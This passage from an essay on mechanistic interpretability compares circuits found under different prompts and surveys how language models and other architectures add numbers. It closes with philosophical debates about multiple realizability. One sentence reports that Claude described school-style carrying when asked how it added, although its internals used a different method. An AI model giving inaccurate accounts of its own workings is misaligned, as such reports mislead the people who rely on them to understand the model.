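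The example also suggests why searches return different circuits. Once ACDC has discarded the edge to R, it can't discard the edge to S without breaking the model. Small differences between prompts can decide which edge it discards first. If three of five searches keep the edge to R and two keep the edge to S, the edges common to all five are not enough for the task, but the edges common to at least three are.

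The Pythia results fit this pattern. At edge level, the universal core recovers only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4b, but the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. So the edges that most searches find are enough for the task, even though few edges appear in every search.

Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band improve accuracy on all bands. In Pythia-1.4b, adding such edges to the universal core raised accuracy by 76 points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, while random edges added 1 point. But in all five models the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that Makou and colleagues added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those that most bands share. If so, the result is more evidence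 that whole circuits transfer well, but little evidence about edges found in only one band. Only 1 or 2% of those edges appeared in all three searches on their band, so most are probably accidents of a particular search.

The difference between the circuits therefore comes largely from the method used to find them. This case also complicates the idea that mechanisms are the same when you describe them more coarsely, because researchers needed the finer evaluation to find out that the circuits could replace each other. In the example, source-level evaluation can't compare the circuit through R with the circuit through S, because it turns both into the full model before the test begins.

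The resulting description, "P's signal reaches at least two of the three later components", is still coarse because it covers both circuits without specifying which two. A coarse description can still need a detailed test, because the level of detail for describing a mechanism is a separate choice from the level for testing it.

Whether a model appears to do a task the same way every time can also depend on the size of the units in its circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. When the units were attention heads and whole neuron layers, a median of 89% of an example's circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the examples. But deleting a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than deleting the circuit for a different task. When the units were single neurons, the circuits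 were much more specific to their tasks, but the recurring share fell to 4%.

Those figures come from one search method. With heads and neuron layers as units, the circuits a second method found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 with the first method's circuits. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56). If changing the method can alter a circuit's structure more than changing the task does, a difference in structure is poor evidence of a difference in mechanism.

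### Whether the copying circuits run one algorithm

Successful transfer shows that a circuit still gets the right answers, but not how it gets them. Some of the better evidence for a shared algorithm comes from attention heads whose roles researchers already understood. A previous-token head marks each word with the word before it. An induction head then finds the word marked with the current word and copies it. In the example, it finds "lamp", which is marked "door". In the Pythia models, 85 to 100% of this mechanism belongs to the universal core. This description has an intermediate variable, the preceding word, and applies to every band.

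Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. They took the residual stream at the last position in a run on a prompt from one band, put it into a run on a prompt from another, and checked whether the output switched to the source prompt's answer. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

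This is weaker evidence than it appears. The reported results are for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the models and a late one in the other two. By then the stream at the last position probably already holds the answer, so the swap doesn't show how the network computed it. Swapping the mark for the preceding word in an earlier layer would be much more informative.

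Frequency did have one real effect. If you decode the residual stream after each layer as though it were the output, the model settles on its final prediction 78 to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72% for common ones. Makou and colleagues don't know why. If the chosen level of description includes how many layers the model needs, the model processes rare and common words differently, even if it copies both by the same steps.

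### A network with two rules

The test would also have found the copying circuits to be the same if it were unable to detect differences. To check whether it could detect one, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table it had memorized in training.

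Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of them, deleting attention heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorized table, while deleting neuron layers did the reverse. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six networks used different components for the two rules.

The transfer test detected the difference in all six. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and 58% accurate on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give about 50%. Overlap averaged 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The overlap expected from the circuits' sizes alone was 0.14.

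This makes it much more believable that the copying circuits have a lot in common. But the two rules were about as different as mechanisms in a transformer can be, since one relied on attention and the other on neurons. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that success here doesn't guarantee that their method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model. The method might well miss a difference like the one between multiplying and averaging if both procedures ran through the same edges.

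They repeated the main transfer tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" to match a subject when a nearer noun has the opposite number, as in "the keys near the cabinet are". Circuits were only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on others, and the advantage was statistically reliable in just one model. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and the asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that the asymmetry in copying came from circuit size. They didn't repeat the interchange interventions or the source-level comparison.

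Makou and colleagues state other limits of the study. For copying, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss a smaller one. ACDC keeps or discards an edge for all word positions at once, so if rare words used an edge at one position and common words used it at another, the circuits would still transfer. The study doesn't look at features inside a component, so an edge that carried different information for different bands would count as the same edge.

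The tests found a small own-band advantage in copying, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they corrupted edges, because it disappears when they set discarded edges to zero instead. This explanation is not very convincing for the three largest models, where zeroing left too little accuracy for a difference to show. They make a similar point about the agreement task. The advantage is small either way, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that most of the structural variation has little effect.

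### Variants of a task

A circuit can fail to transfer when the form of the prompt changes. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as sentences with two names or three. They tested circuits found on one variant with inputs from another, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

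In an object-tracking task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of them. The researchers scored each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit corrupted. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This drop is far larger than the few points that separated the frequency bands.

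Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other. For example, the circuit for three names might contain everything needed for two names, plus some extra steps. The 7 pairs that fail in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't show how much repeating the search would change the result. But repeated searches hardly affected accuracy in the Pythia models, so variation between searches probably can't explain the largest failures.

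These findings don't conflict with the results on word frequency. Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed and changed how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed features that could plausibly require extra or different steps. Their results agree where the studies are most similar. Rai and colleagues also tested a copying task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions.

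Overlap was also a poor predictor of transfer in both studies. The circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 between bands in Pythia-1.4b, where transfer was mostly good. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the models, search methods and circuit sizes differ, but no single overlap cutoff would have predicted transfer correctly in both studies.

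A circuit can score well on two tasks and still contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on each task alone scored poorly on the other, at −0.17 and 0.12. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in one or both of these separate circuits, so it seems to be two mechanisms joined together.

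Their remedy is to group prompts by which edges matter for them and then search for a circuit in each group. For the 7 pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using variant labels. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

Failure to transfer doesn't prove a difference in algorithm either. Suppose a network adds hours on a clock face with two copies of one circuit, using one copy when the first number is odd and the other when it is even. Each copy would fail on the other's inputs because those inputs use the other copy's edges, but both would add angles in the same way. The transfer test therefore checks whether two circuits rely on the same or interchangeable parts of a network. To learn whether they run the same algorithm, a researcher has to name the intermediate variables and intervene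 on them. Rai and colleagues show that models use different parts for different variants of a task, which is a reason to look for different algorithms but does not establish that the models use them.

### The same head with different inputs

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found differences inside the edges, which the frequency study didn't examine. Their method traces a separate circuit for each prompt by working backwards from the answer and identifying the signals (small parts of earlier components' outputs) that cause each attention head to attend where it does.

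For indirect object identification, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clean groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence. So the features of a prompt that affect the circuit can vary from model to model.

In GPT-2 small, one name-mover head copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence, but it uses different signals in the two cases. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name-mover head uses that mark to select the name. When the right name comes first, the mark would pick out the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure instead.

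If that account is right, the model uses one procedure for both kinds of sentence if we describe the procedure only as "find the name that isn't repeated and copy it", but two if we include how the model finds the name. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They also found that the signals reaching the head point in quite different directions in the two cases, a measurement that doesn't depend on those descriptions.

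As Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues didn't test the circuits on one another's prompts. Even if they had, an ordinary edge-level test might have missed the difference, because the same edge can carry either signal. A better test would delete only the "second item" signal. If the account is correct, the model should then do worse on sentences like the one about Kelly but no worse on the others. The account doesn't conflict with the frequency study, which changed the words but not their arrangement and excluded signals within an edge from its scope.

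### Two ways to repeat a phrase

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied how language models get stuck in repetitive loops. They collected ordinary text that led Pythia-1.4b into a loop, then prompted the model with each looping phrase written twice, which made it continue the same loop. The repeated text was identical in both conditions, but the model's confidence was high from the start after ordinary text and became high only after a few repetitions when the prompt was the doubled phrase.

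They also estimated how much each attention head pushed the model to continue the loop rather than break it. Two heads contributed both after ordinary text and after the repeated phrase. A head in layer 8 promoted the loop after ordinary text but suppressed it after the repeated phrase, and one in layer 10 contributed substantially only after the repeated phrase. After ordinary text, the contributions of the two shared heads peaked only once the loop had run about twice, so the model may start repeating through one mechanism and continue through another.

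Makou and colleagues cite this as an example of genuine specialization, in contrast to their own results, but the evidence doesn't meet the standard they set. Mahaut and Franzon extracted no circuits, so they couldn't test one condition's circuit on the other condition's inputs. They read the heads' contributions from activations, without deleting any heads. Redundant routes would also produce the same output through different heads.

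Their other evidence is that the two kinds of loop respond differently when the model picks its next word at random from the most likely candidates. The two conditions therefore differ in more than the single most likely word, as the differences in confidence had already shown. So the model does the same thing in both conditions only if you compare the text and ignore the probabilities.

The model may well use two mechanisms here. This wouldn't contradict the frequency results, because continuing ordinary text and copying a phrase from the prompt are different situations for the model. Deleting the layer 10 head and the layer 8 head separately would test this directly. If the mechanisms are distinct, deleting the layer 10 head should weaken only the loops that start from a repeated phrase, and deleting the layer 8 head should weaken only those that start from ordinary text.

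## What this means for comparing capabilities across architectures

People usually compare models by their scores, without looking at any circuits. When someone reports that two models can both add, the report could mean any of these:

- The models got the same score on a test.
- They run the same algorithm at a stated level of description.
- They will behave alike on sums that nobody has tested.

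Someone who plans to rely on a model cares mostly about how it will perform on untested inputs, but usually has only its test score. The score supports predictions about inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. For example, if a model gets 100 randomly chosen two-digit sums right, its error rate on two-digit sums is probably below 3%, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. This reasoning doesn't extend to sums with twenty digits.

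Equal scores are also weak evidence for a shared algorithm, since a lookup table and a pointer can both get all 144 sums on the twelve-hour dial right. Even identical answers to every possible input wouldn't be enough, since insertion sort and mergesort produce the same sorted lists using different algorithms. A shared algorithm can be good evidence about how networks will behave on untested inputs, depending on what the description of the algorithm leaves out.

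### Two models that add

Suppose two models correctly add any two numbers from 0 to 99. One, the Carrier, adds the way children learn at school. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, and carries the 1 to the next column, where 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

The other model, the Estimator, roughly estimates the total and separately works out the last digit. For 47 + 38, the estimate might be 84 and the last digit is 5. The Estimator then answers 85, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 84.

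Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the Estimator is right whenever its estimate is off by less than 5. Suppose its estimates are always within 2% of the true total. The largest total is 198, and 2% of that is just under 4, so the Estimator makes no mistakes on the test. In general, if the estimates are within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, the method is reliable for totals below $5/\varepsilon$, which is 250 here.

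Two twenty-digit numbers add up to about $10^{20}$, so the estimate could be off by $2 \times 10^{18}$ in either direction. About $4 \times 10^{17}$ numbers in that range end in the right digit, and the Estimator has no way to choose between them, so it would almost never be right. Its answers would have the right last digit and usually the right first digit, with mistakes in between. The Carrier would get every sum right if it treated the other eighteen columns like the first two.

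| Model | Two-digit sums | Twenty-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier that never slips | 100% | 100% |
| Carrier that slips in one column per thousand | 99.8% | 98% |
| Estimator within 2% | 100% | About 0% |

The Carrier that slips does slightly worse than the Estimator on two-digit sums, so a two-digit test would rank them in the wrong order for anyone who needs to add long numbers.

### How fine the description has to be

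"Both models add" is a good description for a claim about two-digit sums, but it is too coarse for a claim about twenty-digit sums, where the two models behave completely differently. This suggests that a description must be detailed enough to determine behavior over the range that the capability claim covers.

To make the rule precise, let $D$ be that range of inputs, $L(s)$ the description of a system $s$ at the chosen level, and $b_D(s)$ the system's answers to every input in $D$. The rule requires that

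$$b_D(s) = g(L(s)) \quad \text{for some rule } g.$$

This is the relation used earlier to define when one description is coarser than another. If it holds, systems with the same description must give the same answers throughout $D$. Otherwise, at least two systems share the description but give different answers somewhere in $D$, so knowing that two systems share it isn't enough to tell whether they will behave alike.

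The description "adds by carrying digits" is too coarse to tell us whether a network can add longer numbers. A network could have one group of components for the units column and another for the tens, carry correctly in both, and have nothing that handles a third column it wasn't trained on. Some small networks come close to this. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer splits addition into parallel streams for different digits, with different algorithms for different positions. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks addition into steps such as adding a pair of digits, making a carry and using one. In its five-digit experiment, the network learned each digit of the answer independently.

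Suppose the description also says that the same step handles every column. This step has only 200 cases, because each number contributes one of ten digits and there may or may not be a carry. Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 cover all of them. So if the description is true, checking 200 cases settles the answers for all $8.1 \times 10^{39}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, which a score on a sample of two-digit sums alone could not do.

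The description still leaves out how the model finds the two digits that belong in a column. A model that lines up short numbers correctly might misalign long ones, and then even a perfect column step would add the wrong digits. To satisfy the rule, the description must also include how the model lines up the digits.

A complete list of a network's weights would also satisfy the rule, but no two separately trained networks would share that description. It makes sense to use the coarsest description that satisfies the rule. For two-digit sums, that description is "adds correctly", so we can compare networks without examining their internals.

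The rule doesn't show that a description is true of a model throughout the range. Interchange interventions on two-digit sums can show that the Carrier uses a carry there, but not that it would reuse the same step in the twentieth column. A researcher could get better evidence by intervening on sums of three, four and five digits and checking whether the same components handle each new column.

### How language models add short numbers

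Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure a generalized helix because a line and a circle together make a helix.

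They tested it by running a model on one sum and patching in the fitted helix for a number from another sum. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, this raised the score of the other sum's answer 86% as much as patching in the real activations did. Patching in a polynomial fit with about as many terms raised it 37% as much.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate how the neurons combine the two helices. A Pizza network also ends up with the total's position on each circle, so their evidence supports a description that covers both algorithms. It doesn't show that the models they studied multiply coordinates.

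In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude model adds 36 and 59 and found something more like the Estimator. One path produced a rough total of around 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When someone asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to its algorithm.

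The two accounts may describe the same kind of computation. Neighboring numbers are 36 degrees apart on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, but only 3.6 degrees apart on one that repeats every 100. If a network can read any angle to within 15 degrees, it gets the last digit exactly but can place the total only to within about 4 on the larger circle. That is precise enough for the Estimator's method, provided the line shows whether the total is nearer 95 or 195. "Rough size plus last digit" would then be a coarser description of a computation with helices. Goodfire describes a related division of work in Llama, which computes sums for periods of 2, 5 and 10 in parallel.

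*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorization. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of some answers. One neuron, for example, favors answers between 150 and 180 in subtraction problems. For 36 + 59, neurons that favor odd answers, answers ending in 5 and answers between 90 and 100 could together pick out 95, although none of them adds the numbers.

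In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers classified 91% of these neurons as heuristics of some recognizable type. Deleting all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that several types contribute to each answer. But the types came from patterns the researchers could recognize, and a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. The list of types may therefore reflect the categories people find natural as much as it reflects the network.

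The heuristic and helix accounts partly describe the same thing in different words. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the helix's circles. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd totals from even ones, and a wave that repeats every 100 is high over one range of totals and low over another. The same neuron could therefore count as a heuristic if you describe when it is active, and as part of a Clock if you give a formula for its input. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their Llama models were closely related.

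They do disagree about whether the neurons share an intermediate variable. Suppose you save the helix for the total when a model computes 20 + 11, then patch it into a run on 36 + 59. If the later neurons all use that helix, the answer should become 31. If each neuron computes its pattern directly from 36 and 59, many will still push the output toward 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments support the shared variable in GPT-J. But the total's helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and Nikankin and colleagues concentrate on Llama3-8B, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

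Neither account is complete. In GPT-J, replacing the important neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept only about 75% of performance, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one method among several. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features (repeating patterns like these circles) as part of a more complicated mechanism. The two positions are compatible if a model computes the helix that represents the total but also has neurons that bypass it.

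What a network learns also depends on its training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication forms an explicit carry when spaces separate the digits. It argues that this doesn't contradict the evidence for heuristics, because the data used to train large language models never required them to carry systematically. But some language models do seem to keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when language models add several numbers, their internal states cluster by the digit to be written and, within each cluster, by the incoming carry. This shows that the states contain information about the carry, but an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it.

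### From short sums to long ones

Llama 3 reads numbers up to 999 as single tokens, so it handles a long number in groups of up to three digits. A twenty-digit number takes seven groups. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching groups in the two numbers, the corresponding group in the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the incoming carry, either 0 or 1. The experiments on numbers from 0 to 99 involved only one group per number and no carry from one group to the next. By the rule, even a complete account of how a model adds 36 and 59 wouldn't tell us how well it adds twenty-digit numbers.

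Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that didn't run code, and most of these models were already making a noticeable number of errors at twenty digits.

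Most errors by those three models were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one were shifted a few places sideways. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Close carry errors made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while misalignment errors made up most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Models that all "add" can therefore fail on long numbers for different reasons.

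A Carrier with random slips would make as many mistakes when a column sums to 4 or 15 as when it sums to 9 or 10. The concentration of errors around 9 and 10 better fits a model that estimates whether a carry is due. This is only indirect evidence, since different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

GPT-5's mistakes also depended on how its tokenizer splits numbers. The tokenizer puts digits into groups of three, with one or two left over if the number's length isn't a multiple of three, and GPT-5 was more accurate when none were left over. A description that predicts GPT-5's accuracy on long sums would have to include this grouping, which someone who studied only how it adds two tokens would miss.

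However, predicting performance on longer inputs doesn't always require examining the model's internals. Bie and colleagues found that a model makes close carry errors roughly as though it had the same independent chance $p$ of failing at each close carry. Ignoring other errors, a sum with $n$ close carries is then correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so if $p$ were 1%, a model would get about 96% of twenty-digit sums and 86% of seventy-five-digit sums right. The formula fits Gemma 3 27B well and some of the other models less well. Where it fits, it satisfies the rule for this kind of error without reference to circuits.

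The comparison also depends on what counts as the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the program or copying the result wrongly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates can't be used to judge how well newer models add.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

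Transformers can look back at every earlier position in a text. Recurrent networks instead read one token at a time and summarize everything so far in a fixed-size state. LSTMs are an older kind of recurrent network. Newer kinds include Gated DeltaNet and Mamba, which is a state-space model.

Two networks that share an algorithm can still differ in capability when one of them has a fixed-size state. Suppose a transformer and a recurrent network both copy lists of random words by finding the current word earlier in the text and copying the word after it. If there are 1,024 possible words, each takes 10 bits to store, so a recurrent state that holds 1,000 bits can store at most 100 of them exactly. Both networks could be perfect on lists of 50 words, but the recurrent one would fail on many lists of 200. To support claims about long lists, a description of the algorithm has to include how much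 each network can store.

Researchers have made few detailed comparisons of this kind. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability still focuses mostly on transformers, and treats it as an open question how a fixed-size state affects what models learn to represent. Barez and colleagues also list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

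In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of how four architectures represent numbers. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet, a Mamba-2 and an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. All four learned the same thing at a coarse level, since their embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 had strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

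They then trained simple linear classifiers to read a number's last digit from its embedding. In the scores below, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect classification. Muon and AdamW are methods of adjusting a network's weights during training.

| Architecture | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
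| LSTM | Not reported | Near 0 |

The transformer does best with Muon, while Mamba-2 does best with AdamW, so a researcher who used only one training method could easily attribute a difference in performance to the architecture. The LSTM's failure isn't a fixed property of recurrent networks, because the last digit became readable once Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip past a layer.

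A repeating pattern can be useless for reading a number's last digit. Suppose each number from 0 to 99 is represented by a single value, its last digit plus three times its tens digit. The average value for numbers ending in 5 is exactly 1 more than for those ending in 4, so the pattern that repeats every 10 numbers is as strong as if the value were just the last digit. But 7 and 14 both get the value 7, so you can't tell from that value whether the number ends in 7 or 4. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a repeating pattern is necessary for a linear classifier to do better than guessing, but not sufficient.

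A plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same repeating patterns as models' representations of numbers. This makes shared patterns weaker evidence for universality. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that models from different families agree perfectly on their 63 strongest frequencies for numbers, but that agreement could partly reflect the training text. The paper also found that the models arrange numbers similarly relative to one another, which is better evidence that they share more than the frequencies.

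Recurrent networks sometimes match transformers more closely. *Transformers learn factored representations*, a 2026 paper, trained both on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking the five separately takes about 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states would take about 136 to capture 95% of the variation. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10, closely matching the transformer. With 64 dimensions it used about 16, and LSTMs also used more than the transformer. All of these networks kept the processes largely separate, so they share a broad strategy but differ in how strictly they follow it.

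A comparison of circuits in Mamba and a transformer gave a more mixed result. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports scores of 0.78 for activation similarity, 0.57 for what it calls architectural equivalence, and only 0.23 for functional similarity. Similar activations evidently don't guarantee similar functions, which is consistent with the LSTM result. But none of these scores shows which intermediate variables, if any, the two circuits share.

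These studies include some large models but mostly examine them at a coarse level. Fu and colleagues could almost perfectly read a number's last digit, and whether the number is odd, from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, but this is evidence about the models' representations, not about how they add. Nikankin and colleagues examined arithmetic circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters, all of them transformers. Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of closed frontier models, so they have to rely on the models' errors, as Bie and colleagues did, or on what the companies publish. Frontier models also often write out intermediate steps or run code. In those cases, a circuit that produces an answer in one pass would be only part of how the system adds.

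### Whether the details of implementation matter

McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that even if a capability can have many realizers, it doesn't follow that the details of any one realizer are irrelevant to studying it. They think that inference confuses two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has *ontological* autonomy if its categories aren't identical to any physical categories, and *methodological* autonomy if researchers can and should study the mind without studying the brain. McGrath and Russin think multiple realizability supports only ontological autonomy.

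The main example is chess. You can play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so a pawn isn't any particular kind of object. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from noticing that the pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, since this suggests that they all move in the same way. Researchers who study minds or networks are in the same position, because they don't know the rules in advance either.

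McGrath and Russin use this to answer Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks at best implement symbolic systems, so psychologists can ignore the networks. McGrath and Russin reply that "not all implementation is 'mere'". For example, if a language model turns out to use syntactic structure, studying it could still show that the structure differs from what linguists expected.

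They make the same point against Bechtel and Mundale. They read the two as arguing that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and that because neuroscience is relevant, mental states aren't multiply realized. The first premise fails if multiple realizability doesn't imply methodological autonomy. This reply seems right, but it doesn't address the argument about mismatched grain, which doesn't depend on whether neuroscience is useful.

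The chess example makes clues from implementation look more reliable than they are. The transformer and the LSTM show the same repeating patterns, but the last digit is readable only in the transformer. The patterns are like chess pieces that look the same but move differently, so a resemblance is a good reason to run a test but can't replace the test.

McGrath and Russin claim only that implementation *can* matter to higher-level theories, and leave open whether it must. The case that it matters is stronger for claims about capabilities. The size of the Estimator's errors is a detail if you only want to know whether it adds, but that size determines how large the numbers can get before the Estimator can no longer add them.

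### A common property or a useful description

Suppose a transformer and a Mamba model both use one column step for addition, and swapping carries between runs has the predicted effect in each. A realist would say that the models share a real property, while an instrumentalist would say only that the same description is useful for predicting both.

McGrath and Russin give the realist an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that we should believe in the things our best explanations require. The limit of $5/\varepsilon$ explains why any Estimator fails above a certain total, whether it's made of neurons or brass gears. A separate list of weights for each machine would let you predict every failure, but it wouldn't show that the machines all fail for the same reason. If explaining this requires a shared algorithm, we have as much reason to believe in the algorithm as in other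 things scientists can't observe directly.

An instrumentalist can reply that people need the algorithm only because they can't work out everything from the weights. The choice of description also depends on what a researcher wants to know, as the different versions of Euclid's method show. In the tiny XOR network, two different algorithms passed every intervention test. If passing were enough to make an algorithm real, that network would really be running both.

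The first part of this reply isn't very strong, because choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. A researcher who decides to ask about carries has no control over what happens when she swaps one. The XOR network is a harder case for the realist. More varied tests might favor one of the algorithms, but if no test ever did, it would be hard to say what made one of them the real one.

Another argument against realism comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who pointed out in 1992 that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If you test only jadeite, you learn nothing about nephrite, so jade is a poor category for scientific laws. "Can add" has the same problem, because you could test a thousand Carriers on twenty-digit numbers without learning how an Estimator would do. A single column step that works for every column looks like a better category, because a weakness found in one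 model, such as failing when a column adds up to exactly 10, is at least worth looking for in another.

An instrumentalist can agree and add that this is just what it means for a description to be useful. But the two views lead to different expectations about new systems. If a description works in ten transformers because they share a real property, it wouldn't be surprising if it also worked in a recurrent network with the same capability. There is less reason to expect that if the description has merely been useful so far. Even if it did work there, that wouldn't settle which view is right, since both kinds of network might have learned what it describes from the same text, as they did with the repeating patterns in numbers.
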